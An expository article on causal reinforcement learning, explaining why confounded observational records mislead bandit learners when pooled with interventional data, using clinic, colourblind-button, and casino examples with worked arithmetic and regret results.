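# Confounded Observational Data in Reinforcement Learning, and the Error of Pooling It with Interventional Data

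## Background: seeing an action chosen and choosing it oneself

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how good the outcome was), and adjusts what it does next. The simplest such problem is the bandit, named after the slot machine. In each round the agent picks one of several actions (the arms) and receives a reward, and the next round starts afresh. A clinic that must choose between two treatments for each new patient faces a bandit problem, with a reward of 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that picks an action from the information the agent has. In a plain bandit the agent knows nothing about the current round, so a policy is either a single arm or a set of probabilities over the arms.

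A learner usually has some data before it starts acting. The clinic, for example, has files on earlier patients whose treatments were chosen by doctors. The rule the doctors followed, written or not, is the behaviour policy. Their files are observational data, which record the actions another agent chose for its own reasons and the rewards that followed. Interventional data record actions that the learner or a randomiser set without using anything hidden from the learner, again with the rewards. Both kinds of data have rows of the same form, an action and a reward. Naive pooling merges them and treats every row as interventional. Whether this does harm depends on why the doctors chose the treatments they did.

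### A drug for the wealthy

Doctors know things about their patients that aren't in the medical record, such as how wealthy they are. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which wealthy patients tend to get a certain treatment because they can afford it. They are also less likely to become seriously ill, whatever treatment they get, because they can afford a healthier life. Wealth is then a hidden confounder, U, which is an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the reward.

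In an invented example, half the patients are wealthy. Doctors give the drug to 90% of wealthy patients and 10% of the others. The drug lowers the chance of recovery by 0.1 in both groups.

| | Recovery, wealthy | Recovery, others | Mean when seen | Mean when imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| No drug | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Nine in ten of the patients who took the drug are wealthy, so their recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Only one in ten of those who didn't take it is wealthy, so their rate is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44. In these records, the drug appears to help a lot. But half of all patients are wealthy, so the recovery rate would be 0.50 if the clinic gave everyone the drug and 0.60 if it gave it to no one.

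The general formulas do the same arithmetic. Write E[Y | x] for the mean reward among rounds in which an observer sees the agent choose x, and E[Y | do(x)] for the mean reward when someone imposes x. (The "do" notation is due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl.) If U covers everything that influences both action and reward, then

E[Y | x] = Σ_u P(u | x) · E[Y | x, u]

E[Y | do(x)] = Σ_u P(u) · E[Y | x, u]

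Both lines contain the same term E[Y | x, u], the recovery rate under a given treatment for either wealthy or other patients, but they weight it differently. The upper line weights each kind of patient by its share among those who got x, because seeing x is evidence about U. The lower line uses the shares in the whole population, because imposing x is no evidence about U. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) likewise describes conditioning as restricting attention to a sub-population and intervening as acting on everyone.

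Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, model an environment as a set of mechanisms. Here, the doctor's habits are the mechanism that produces the action, and the patient's biology is the mechanism that produces the reward. An intervention replaces the first mechanism but leaves the biology and the distribution of U unchanged, which is why the weights can change while the rest stays the same.

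Suppose the clinic has 1,000 records, 500 for each choice, and pools them with new randomised trials, split evenly between the choices. As trials are added, the pooled estimate for the drug falls on average from 0.66 towards 0.50, and the estimate for no drug rises from 0.44 towards 0.60. The two become equal only after 1,100 trials of each choice, so it takes 2,200 randomised trials to offset the drug's apparent advantage in the 1,000 confounded records. If the clinic had discarded the records, it would have needed around 200 trials of each choice for the true difference of 0.1 to reach two standard errors.

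### When the records include the confounder

Observational records can sometimes be used despite confounding. If the files had included wealth, the clinic could have computed the interventional mean from observational data alone, by finding the recovery rate for each treatment within each wealth group and averaging the groups by their shares in the population. For the drug, this gives the correct answer, 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50. This method is called adjustment; Gasse and colleagues call it deconfounding. An equivalent method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each reward by the probability with which the behaviour policy chose that action for that kind of patient, so patients who received a treatment the doctors rarely gave to people like them count for more. Both methods require U to be in the records, but the learner does not need to observe it when it later acts.

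Adjustment also requires that doctors have tried every action at every value of U, a condition called positivity. Bareinboim and colleagues use a clinic that violates this condition as a running example. Its patients differ only in age, which is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.3 (with the example's free parameter set to 0.1). In the records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, compared with 37.5% of those on treatment 1. But if everyone received treatment 0, 40% would recover, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1. Recording ages would not reveal this, because no patient under 0.8 ever got treatment 0, so the records contain no data on how such patients respond to it.

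Positivity can hold even when some combinations of confounder and action have few records. In the wealth example, only about 50 of the 1,000 records are of non-wealthy patients who took the drug, and half of the adjusted estimate for the drug depends on them.

If the records omit U, collecting more of the same data does not help. A world where wealth plays no part and the drug really raises recovery from 0.44 to 0.66 would produce the same table of treatments and outcomes as the world where the drug does harm. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a similar result for Markov decision processes, where actions also change the situation the agent faces next. For any such environment that allows hidden confounding, another exists with the same observed transitions and rewards but different effects of imposed actions. The records do confine E[Y | do(x)] to an interval, called the natural bounds, which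 the section "Past records fed to a UCB learner: pooling them or deriving bounds from them" uses.

### No unmeasured confounding

Most methods for learning from other agents' records avoid this problem by assuming no unmeasured confounding. For a bandit, let S be the information the learner has about the current round (none, in a plain bandit), and let Y_x be the reward the round would yield under action x. The assumption holds if, given S, the recorded action is independent of Y_x for every x. Then E[Y | x, s] = E[Y | do(x), s] wherever the records contain action x at s. In terms of the two formulas, P(u | x) equals P(u), so the weights are the same.

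Bareinboim and colleagues define the condition through the causes of the action, which makes it easier to check in a concrete example. Every cause of the action that the model includes as a variable must be in the history available to the learner. Anything else that affects the action must be noise that is independent of the unrecorded influences on every other variable. A factor that affects only the action, or only the reward, does not cause confounding.

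Whether data are confounded depends on both the agent that acted and the learner that reads the records. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, illustrate this with a player who shoots exactly when healthy and close to the goal. The shot goes in if the player is healthy and close and the goalkeeper is not healthy. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy half the time. A coach who knows positions but not health sees shots from close range score half the time. If the coach orders a shot from close range, it scores only a quarter of the time, because a player ordered to shoot is healthy only half the time. The player knows their own health, and a shot they take when healthy and close scores half the time whether they take it out of habit or deliberately, so the same match records are confounded for the coach but not for the player.

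A learner's own trials meet the condition because its choice in each round depends only on its policy, past rounds and perhaps a random number. In a bandit, none of these is related to the wealth of the patient who has just arrived. Bareinboim and colleagues state this as a lemma: under any policy that uses only the learner's own information, no unmeasured confounding holds in the resulting data, even if it failed in the environment beforehand. Randomisation is one way to achieve this. They recount that R. A. Fisher came to it through field trials of pesticides. Farmers tended to treat their best land, which then yielded more, so Fisher assigned the treatment to plots at random. A fixed rule would also work, provided that it uses no hidden information and tries each action in each situation the learner can distinguish.

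Schulte and Poupart's case for online learning depends on the agent having access to the causes of its own actions. This seems right for a program that computes its action from stored inputs. It is less obvious for people, who often cannot say why they acted, or for a machine that adopts a person's impulse. Such an agent can learn something from its intent, the action it was about to take before it reconsidered, as the section "Two slot machines that exploit habit: when randomised trials are not enough" explains.

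A learner can treat another agent's records like its own if that agent saw no more than the learner and the learner takes into account what they both saw. The agent need not have acted well. Gasse and colleagues give the example of Atari video games, where a human player presumably has only the picture and the sound. Schulte and Poupart add the games of Go masters used to train the program AlphaGo, since Go has no hidden information. The condition fails in a driving example from Gasse and colleagues. Human drivers brake when they see someone waiting to cross, but the car's camera has a narrower view and does not capture the pedestrian until they step into the road. A robot that learns from the camera's records would find that people appear in front of the car whenever the driver brakes, and might conclude that never braking would avoid hitting anyone.

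No one can confirm this condition from the records. Bareinboim and colleagues call it opaque and untestable in practice, and give the example of health records where doctors prescribed a new drug mainly to patients with better access to good care. The condition remains an assumption unless someone randomised the actions or knows what the acting agent could see.

### Regret, and two ways to learn by trial

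A learner that runs its own trials pays for them, since every round spent on a bad arm loses reward. Regret measures the loss against a stated best policy. With the best single arm x* as the standard, the regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T · E[Y | do(x*)] − Σ_t E[Y | do(x_t)]

where x_t is the arm the learner played in round t. In the wealth example the best arm is no drug, each use of the drug costs 0.1, and a clinic that prescribes it to 1,000 patients has a regret of 100. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks to zero. The choice of standard matters. A policy that could see wealth, or some other clue to U, might beat every single arm, and regret against that policy would be larger.

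Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the mean reward of each arm. In each round it draws one value at random from each distribution, plays the arm with the highest draw, and updates that arm's distribution with the reward. If rewards are 0 or 1, it only needs to count each arm's successes and failures. An arm with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw and gets played. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the best arm has the highest draw in nearly every round. Confounded records can keep the learner from finding the best arm for a long time. If the clinic enters its 1,000 files as counts, the learner starts with 330 successes in 500 for the drug and 220 in 500 for no drug, so it almost always prescribes the drug. Its estimate for the drug falls towards 0.50, which is still above 0.44, and its estimate for no drug hardly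 changes because it rarely tries that arm.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner does not choose arms at random. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and plays the arm with the highest total. In the version that Bareinboim and colleagues present, the margin in round t for an arm with N trials is √(2 ln t / N), and an arm with no trials has an infinite total. A high total means either that the arm is good or that there is little data on it, and playing it is sensible in both cases. For fixed gaps between the arms, regret then grows only with the logarithm of T. In their simulations, with a gap of 0.1, randomising for a well-chosen number of rounds and then committing to the better arm did slightly better than UCB. But choosing that number well requires knowing the gap and T in advance, and without that knowledge UCB generally did better. The margin comes from an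 inequality about averages of rewards from imposed actions. Adding confounded records increases N and shrinks the margin, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

### Logged, predicted and deployed reward

Three averages help show what goes wrong in such cases. Logged reward is the mean reward in the records, so it describes the behaviour policy. Predicted reward is the mean reward the fitted model predicts for the policy derived from it. Deployed reward is the mean reward that policy earns in use. The clinic can compute the first two from its files, but it can learn the third only by treating patients under that policy or by knowing the true mechanism.

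In the wealth example, the logged reward is 0.55, because half the patients took the drug and recovered at a rate of 0.66, while the other half recovered at 0.44. A model fitted to the records recommends the drug for everyone and predicts a reward of 0.66. The deployed reward is 0.50, lower than the doctors' 0.55. Without unmeasured confounding, predicted and deployed reward would agree up to sampling error. With confounding, the prediction tends to be too high, because fitting selects the arm with the highest estimated reward, and that estimate can be highest because the confounder inflated it. If the records had included wealth, adjusting for it would have led the clinic to withhold the drug, and predicted and deployed reward would both have been 0.60.

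## Two buttons and a hidden light: how good records produce a poor policy

In the wealth example, the doctors did slightly worse than a clinic that never prescribed the drug. But a policy fitted to an agent's records can fail badly even when the agent is very good at its task. Gasse and colleagues illustrate this with a door, a light and two buttons. The light is red in 60% of rounds and green in the rest. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. The learner is colourblind. It knows that the outcome depends on both the light and the button, but not how.

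An open door gives a reward of 1. If the learner presses A in every round, the door opens whenever the light is red, so E[Y | do(A)] = 0.60. Likewise, E[Y | do(B)] = 0.40. Someone who can't see the light can do no better than press A every time.

Now suppose the learner has watched a demonstrator who sees colours and mostly uses them, pressing A with probability 0.9 on red and 0.4 on green. Gasse and colleagues give these probabilities. They do not report the success rates and thresholds that follow, which are calculated from their tables.

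| Light | Button | Share of records | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | opens |
| Red | B | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | stays shut |
| Green | A | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | stays shut |
| Green | B | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | opens |

The demonstrator presses A in 0.54 + 0.16 = 0.70 of rounds and B in the other 0.30. The learner's records contain the button and the outcome but not the colour, so all it can compute is

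E[Y | A] = 0.54 / 0.70 = 0.771

E[Y | B] = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80

B looks slightly better, so the learner presses B in every round. The logged reward is 0.54 + 0.24 = 0.78, the predicted reward is 0.80, and the deployed reward is 0.40. The prediction looks believable because it is only a little above what the demonstrator achieved.

The fall from 0.78 to 0.40 has two causes. The first 0.18 is lost because the learner cannot see the light's colour. No colourblind learner can earn more than 0.60, whatever method of analysis is used. The other 0.20 is lost because confounding leads the learner to choose B over A. The light is green 80% of the time when the demonstrator presses B, but only 40% of the time when the learner does.

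If the demonstrator had also been colourblind, the two success rates would have been 0.60 and 0.40, however often the demonstrator pressed each button. If the demonstrator had said the colour aloud before each press, the learner could have adjusted for it, as the clinic could for wealth.

### Weighting by the recorded frequencies

Inverse propensity weighting would also correct the error if the learner knew how likely each press was given the light. Successes with A make up 54% of all records, and the demonstrator pressed A with probability 0.9 in each of those rounds, so the estimate for A is 0.54 / 0.9 = 0.60. The same calculation for B gives 0.24 / 0.6 = 0.40, and both estimates are correct.

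Without the colours, the learner might substitute the overall frequency of each button, 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B. The estimates are then 0.54 / 0.70 = 0.771 and 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, the same means it started with, because dividing the frequency of successes with a button by the frequency of that button gives its mean success rate.

Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, derive the size of this bias. For a policy that always picks x, it is the average over all records of

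Y · 1{action = x} · (1 / P(x) − 1 / P(x | u))

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 if the record contains action x and 0 otherwise. For A this gives 0.54 × (1/0.70 − 1/0.9) = 0.171, and for B it gives 0.24 × (1/0.30 − 1/0.6) = 0.40. The formula contains P(x | u), which the learner doesn't have, so it explains the bias but can't remove it.

Standard checks on the weights don't detect the problem either. One compares the probabilities used in the weights with the action frequencies in the data, and here the two are equal by construction. Another checks that the weights average to 1. When the learner evaluates A, 70% of the door records have weight 1/0.70 and the rest have weight 0, so the average is 1. Jeunen and London prove that this holds for any policy. The correct weights would also pass, since 0.54/0.9 + 0.16/0.4 = 1.

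Jeunen and London's own example concerns recommendations. One item has broad appeal and earns 0.7 from every user, while a niche item earns 1 from some users and nothing from the others. The existing system uses information about who likes the niche item, and usually shows each user the item that suits them. Suppose 40% of users like the niche item and the system shows the wrong item 10% of the time. Showing the niche item to everyone would earn an average of 0.40. But the system shows it to only 42% of users, and 36% of all users both see it and like it, so its recorded average is 0.36 / 0.42 = 0.857, higher than the broad item's 0.7. The broad item has the higher recorded average only if the system errs more than 22% of the time. In simulations with two million records, Jeunen and London likewise found that weighting by recorded frequencies picked the wrong item until the system's choices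 were close enough to random.

*Policy Evaluation with Latent Confounders via Optimal Balance* (Bennett and Kallus, 2019) shows that when records contain only proxies for the confounder, no single set of weights gives unbiased estimates for every way the reward might depend on the confounder. The door example illustrates why. A weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11, on each press of A yields the right value of 0.60. But if A opened the door on green instead of red, only 16% of records would be successes with A, the true value would be 0.40, and the weight would have to be 2.5. The light and the demonstrator's habits are the same in both cases, so we could know both perfectly and still not know which weight to use.

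As in the wealth example, a world without confounding could have produced the same records. In that world, the door ignores the light and opens 77.1% of the time for A and 80% of the time for B, so the naive learner would be right. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) states more generally that the records do not determine a policy's value when there is unobserved confounding.

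### Better demonstrators, worse records

It's tempting to blame the demonstrator's mistakes, since they press the wrong button in 22% of rounds. But fewer mistakes can make matters worse. Let a be the probability that the demonstrator presses A on red, and b the probability that they press A on green. If they use both buttons, B has the higher success rate in the records exactly when

0.16 · b(1 − b) > 0.36 · a(1 − a)

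The product a(1 − a) is zero if the demonstrator always does the same thing when the light is red, and largest if they choose at random. So the ranking in the records depends on where the demonstrator's choices vary, not on which button is better for someone who can't see the light. For a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the two sides are 0.0384 and 0.0324, so B ranks slightly higher.

| A on red | A on green | Success when A seen | Success when B seen | Logged | Predicted | Deployed |
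|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.771 | 0.800 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.788 | 0.976 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.931 | 0.857 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 or 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.652 | 1.000 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Three of the demonstrators come from Gasse and colleagues; the one with a = 0.99 and the one with b = 0.10 are invented variations. If the demonstrator improves on red, from 0.90 to 0.99, they almost never press B at the wrong time. Those failures had kept B's success rate down, so B now looks nearly certain to work. If they improve on green instead, the learner correctly chooses A but still predicts 0.93 and earns 0.60.

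A perfect demonstrator presses A on every red and B on every green. Every press opens the door, so both buttons look certain to work and the learner has no basis for choosing between them. It expects to succeed every time, but its average reward is 0.60 or 0.40, depending on how it breaks the tie. Recording the light would not allow adjustment, because positivity fails. The demonstrator never presses A on green or B on red, so the records also fit a door that opens for either button regardless of the light.

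In the last row of the table, every press of B succeeds. Under the settings in the code that Gasse and colleagues released, this demonstrator presses A on every red and on 80% of greens. They overuse A, so all their failures come from pressing A. They press B in only 8% of rounds, always on green. The learner concludes that B never fails and predicts a success rate of 1.00, but it earns 0.40, compared with the demonstrator's 0.68.

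### Adding the learner's own trials to the pool

Suppose now that the learner can also press the buttons itself. It has n observational records from the demonstrator with a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, and it adds m trials of each button. With the demonstrator's presses at their expected numbers, the naively pooled means are on average

A: (0.54n + 0.60m) / (0.70n + m)

B: (0.24n + 0.40m) / (0.30n + m)

Setting them equal and multiplying out gives m² + nm − 0.03n² = 0, so A overtakes B at m = n(√1.12 − 1)/2, or about 0.029n. That is about 15 trials per button with 512 records (the largest number Gasse and colleagues use) and about 290 with 10,000 records.

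| Trials per button, n = 512 | Pooled mean, A | Pooled mean, B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.771 | 0.800 |
| 15 | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| 100 | 0.734 | 0.642 |
| 500 | 0.672 | 0.494 |

B's estimate falls faster because there are fewer records of B to dilute and because its initial bias was larger. The learner picks the right button long before it has a good estimate of how well that button works. After 100 trials of each button, its estimate for A is still 0.73. Getting within 0.01 of the true value of 0.60 would take about 5,800 trials per button.

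The same algebra works for any demonstrator at this door. The pooled means are equal when

0.2 · m(m + n) = n² · [0.16 · b(1 − b) − 0.36 · a(1 − a)]

as long as the bracket is positive. Doubling n then doubles the m that solves the equation, so more records always demand proportionally more trials. For the demonstrator whose every press of B succeeds, the threshold is about 0.115n, which is 59 trials per button for 512 records and about 1,150 for 10,000. The clinic in the wealth example needed even more, 1,100 trials of each choice for only 1,000 records. The true difference between its choices was 0.1, half that between the buttons, and half of its records were of the drug. Only 8% of this demonstrator's records are of B, so new trials dilute B's inflated average much faster. With the perfect demonstrator the bracket is zero, so A moves ahead on average with the first trial of each button.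 The values are still far off, though. With 512 records and 15 trials per button, the pooled mean for A is 0.98.

These thresholds assume that the learner divides its trials equally. A learner trying to earn reward would instead press whichever button has the higher pooled mean. If we ignore chance variation, a learner with 512 records presses B about 12 times before B's estimate falls below A's. It then presses A, whose estimate also falls because A works less well than the records suggest, until B looks better again. The learner keeps returning to B until B's pooled mean is down to 0.60, which takes 0.3n presses of B in the long run. Each press adds 0.2 to the regret, so the total is eventually 0.06n, or about 31 for 512 records and 600 for 10,000. A learner without records must also try B sometimes, but how often does not depend on n.

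*Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) reports similar harm to learners that set prices. In its experiments, UCB and Thompson sampling were given records from a different market, and both accumulated regret faster than they did without them. The bias came from the difference between markets, not from a hidden confounder, but either kind of bias can mislead a learner that pools the data. *Using Confounded Data in Latent Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which naive use of confounded records made learning less efficient. The section "A model that marks each record as seen or done: the door and tiger experiments" describes the door simulations.

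The learner can reduce the error by counting each record as less than a full trial. If every record counts as a tenth, 10,000 records act like 1,000 and the threshold falls from 290 trials per button to 29. But the right discount depends on the size of the bias, which the learner doesn't know. Too small a discount leaves much of the error, and too large a one wastes records that may be sound. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) proves an impossibility result for algorithms that try to adapt to such data without a known limit on the bias.

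### Bias is not sampling noise

With few records, chance can outweigh the bias. In 512 records, B's expected lead over A is 0.029, with a standard error of about 0.039. A would therefore come out ahead by luck in roughly 23% of such data sets, and the learner would choose correctly. In 10,000 records, the same lead is more than three standard errors, so the learner chooses B almost every time. The learner's expected reward when deployed, before it runs any trials of its own, falls from about 0.45 with 512 records to about 0.40 with 10,000.

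Noise is the only source of error in the learner's own trials. With 48 trials of each button and no records, the true difference of 0.20 reaches two standard errors. If the learner pools those trials with the 512 records, the difference in pooled means is only about 1.3 standard errors. With 10,000 records and 290 trials per button, the trials alone put A ahead by nearly five standard errors, but the pooled learner is still about as likely to pick B as A.

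A small p-value therefore gives little assurance that a policy is better. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) tested five families of reinforcement learning algorithms for choosing anti-clotting drugs, using the records of 44,894 stroke patients. A standard method for predicting a policy's reward from records estimated an improvement of 0.0069, with a p-value of 0.048. When Rhee added a penalty for early neurological deterioration to the reward, the estimate rose to 0.0101 and the p-value fell to 0.0002. The study's overall result was null, and Rhee warns that these two estimates, which both relied on a confounded reward function, could have supported a premature claim of improvement.

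## Two slot machines that exploit habit: when randomised trials are not enough

In the wealth and door examples, the learner could have found its best policy from its own trials alone, and the confounded records only hindered it. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) introduces two games where trials are not enough. Even with unlimited randomised trials, a player earns much less than they could, because the trials discard useful information about what the player was about to do.

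### The Greedy Casino

A casino finds that it can predict which slot machine customers will play from whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. In Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee's version, the machines stand in pairs, one quiet and one blinking. Machine 1 is the one the gambler arrives at, and machine 2 is its neighbour. Sober gamblers are shy and play the quiet machine, while drunk gamblers play the blinking one. They don't realise that they do this. Half of all gamblers are drunk, and half arrive at a blinking machine, independently of whether they are drunk.

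The casino then installs machines that sense whether the gambler is drunk and adjust the odds. A win gives a reward of 1.

| Gambler | Machine 1 | Plays by habit | Chance of winning, machine 1 | Chance of winning, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | quiet | machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | blinking | machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | quiet | machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | blinking | machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

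In every row, habit leads the gambler to the worse machine. Gamblers choose machine 1 either when they are sober and it is quiet or when they are drunk and it is blinking, and the two cases are equally common. So E[Y | machine 1] = (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15, and the same calculation gives 0.15 for machine 2.

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and pay them to play a machine picked at random. All four rows are then equally likely for each machine, so E[Y | do(machine 1)] = (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.30, and machine 2 also comes to 0.30. The casino passes the inspection, although its ordinary customers win only 15% of the time.

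But if every gambler played the machine they did not intend to play, they would win with probability 0.50 when sober and 0.40 when drunk, or 0.45 on average.

An ordinary bandit algorithm can't reach a win probability of 0.45. It picks a machine based on past plays and rewards, which carry no information about the gambler who has just walked in, so each play wins with probability 0.30 whatever mix of machines it settles on. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl tried four standard algorithms, including Thompson sampling and UCB, and all of them chose the better machine about half the time. The experiments measure regret against the best machine for the gambler's actual state, so regret grows by 0.15 per round for as long as play continues. Measured against the best single machine, regret would be zero, because both machines are equally good overall.

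A model fitted to the logged records predicts the logged reward of 0.15, but the reward in deployment is 0.30 for either machine. Naive pooling can't lead the learner to a worse machine, because neither is worse on average. However, it hides the gap between 0.15 and 0.30, which is the only sign in the data that the gamblers' habits matter.

### Intent, and which rewards the records reveal

Forney and Bareinboim (2018), in *Counterfactual Randomization*, define an agent's intent as the choice it would make if left alone, given the hidden factors in that round. This is the choice the behaviour policy would output. Because the hidden factors influence the intent, the intent carries information about them. A gambler about to play machine 1 is either sober while machine 1 is quiet or drunk while machine 1 is blinking. The learner can use this information without knowing that drink and lights are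 the hidden factors.

Let i be the intent and Y_a the reward that the round would yield under action a. An ordinary bandit algorithm looks for the action with the highest E[Y | do(a)]. The intent-based rule is to play the action with the highest

E[Y_a | i]

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call this the regret decision criterion, because it asks whether the player would regret following their impulse. For the Greedy Casino, the values are:

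| Intended machine | Mean reward, plays machine 1 | Mean reward, plays machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Machine 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Observational data can fill the two cells where the action matches the intent. Someone who freely played machine 1 must have intended to, so their result belongs in the top left cell. This relies on consistency, the principle that a gambler who wins on a machine of their own choosing would also have won if someone had made them play it in the same circumstances. In symbols, E[Y_a | i = a] = E[Y | a]. Observational data can't fill the other two cells, because it includes nobody who intended to play one machine and played the other.

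The learner can fill those cells by experiment. It stops gamblers who are about to play, notes their intent, and then assigns them a machine at random. With only two machines there is also a shortcut that works even if the experimenters never wrote down anyone's intent. Half of all gamblers intend each machine, so the randomised mean for machine 2 is an average of two cells:

0.30 = 0.5 · E[Y_2 | intent 1] + 0.5 · 0.15

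This gives E[Y_2 | intent 1] = 0.45. So the learner can work out the best policy from the records and the trials if it keeps them apart. If it pools them, it gets two means between 0.15 and 0.30 that differ only by chance or by how many trials each machine received. With more than two machines, each randomised mean gives one equation with several unknowns, so this calculation no longer works (the section "Four slot machines: combining observed, randomised and intent-specific data" covers such a case).

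A learner that saw only the gambler's intent would earn 0.45, the same as one that saw both the lights and whether the gambler was drunk. If it saw only whether the gambler was drunk, it would earn 0.30, because each machine pays 0.30 on average to sober and drunk gamblers alike. If it saw only the lights, it could earn 0.35 by always picking the blinking machine. Intent is so informative because the casino designed its odds around the gamblers' habits, so a gambler's habitual choice reveals which machine is worse.

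Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee prove that the best policy that uses intent is never worse than the best policy that doesn't, because a learner can always ignore the intent. They also show that the two are equally good when there is no unmeasured confounding. But they prove that in some bandit problems, every learner that ignores intent earns at least 0.5 less per round than the best policy that uses it. One example is a casino with two machines where gamblers intend to play each equally often, and would always lose on the machine they intend to play and always win on the other.

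Knowing intent does not always help, even when the data are confounded. In the wealth example, patients do better without the drug whether they are wealthy or not, so knowing what the doctor meant to prescribe would not change the clinic's decision. In the door example, if the colourblind learner could see which button the demonstrator was about to press, its best policy would be to press the same one, which would open the door 78% of the time instead of 60%.

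### Paradoxical Switching

In the other game, which Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call Paradoxical Switching, the gamblers have the same habits but the machines have different odds.

| Gambler | Machine 1 | Plays by habit | Chance of winning, machine 1 | Chance of winning, machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | quiet | machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Sober | blinking | machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | quiet | machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
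| Drunk | blinking | machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Among gamblers who choose freely, those on machine 1 win with probability 0.40 and those on machine 2 with probability (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. In a randomised trial, the probability of winning is (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.40)/4 = 0.35 on machine 1 and (0.60 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.60)/4 = 0.375 on machine 2. So machine 1 looks far better in the records of free choices, but machine 2 is slightly better in the trial.

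The trial is right about the best single machine. A learner that must send everyone to the same one should choose machine 2. But the average of 0.375 covers two very different groups:

| Intended machine | Mean reward, plays machine 1 | Mean reward, plays machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Machine 2 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Machine 2 pays well for people who were about to play machine 1 and badly for people who were about to play machine 2. The best policy is again to play the machine one did not intend to play, which earns (0.60 + 0.30)/2 = 0.45. As before, the values 0.40 and 0.15 come from the records, and the learner can calculate the other two from the randomised means: (0.375 − 0.5 · 0.15)/0.5 = 0.60 and (0.35 − 0.5 · 0.40)/0.5 = 0.30.

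Naive pooling can lead the learner to choose the worse machine in this game. Suppose it has 1,000 records, 500 per machine, and adds m randomised trials of each. The pooled means are equal when 200 + 0.35m = 75 + 0.375m, which gives m = 5,000. It would therefore take 10,000 trials to undo the effect of 1,000 records, and the resulting policy would still earn only 0.375. A learner that always plays the machine with the higher pooled mean would never correct the error, because it would keep choosing the option that looks better in its records, like the clinic in the wealth example. The logged reward is 0.275, while a policy chosen from the records alone has a predicted reward of 0.40 and earns 0.35 when deployed.

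### Causal Thompson Sampling

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl build the intent-based rule into an algorithm, Causal Thompson Sampling. It keeps a separate estimate for each cell of the intent-by-action table. Before play starts, it uses the observational records to fill the two cells where action and intent agree.

At the start of each round, the algorithm receives the player's intent, say machine 1. It looks up the estimated reward for going against the intent, Q1, and for following it, Q2. It draws a random value for each machine, as in ordinary Thompson sampling, but only from the distributions for this intent. Before comparing the draws, it multiplies the draw for the machine with the lower estimate by 1 − |Q1 − Q2|. It plays the machine with the higher result and uses the reward to update the cell for that intent and action.

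In the Greedy Casino, Q1 settles near 0.45 and Q2 near 0.15, so the multiplier is about 0.70. A draw of 0.40 for the intended machine is then reduced to 0.28. This handicap is a heuristic that makes the algorithm commit sooner to the machine that seems better, and the paper justifies it by faster convergence in simulations. However, a few unlucky plays at the start could make the better machine look worse, and the algorithm would then handicap the wrong one.

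The experiment compared three learners. The first used standard Thompson sampling and ignored intent. The second used Thompson sampling with intent as a context, meaning information the learner receives before it chooses, and kept separate estimates for each intent. The third used Causal Thompson Sampling. Each run lasted 1,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs.

| Learner | Mean regret, Greedy Casino | Mean regret, Paradoxical Switching |
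|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Thompson sampling with intent as context | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The figures for the standard learner are close to what the payout tables imply. In the Greedy Casino it loses 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 per round, or 150 over 1,000 rounds. In Paradoxical Switching it would lose 75 if it always played machine 2 and 100 if it always played machine 1. Its regret of 83.56 suggests that it played machine 1 in about a third of rounds, which is plausible when the machines differ by only 0.025 per round.

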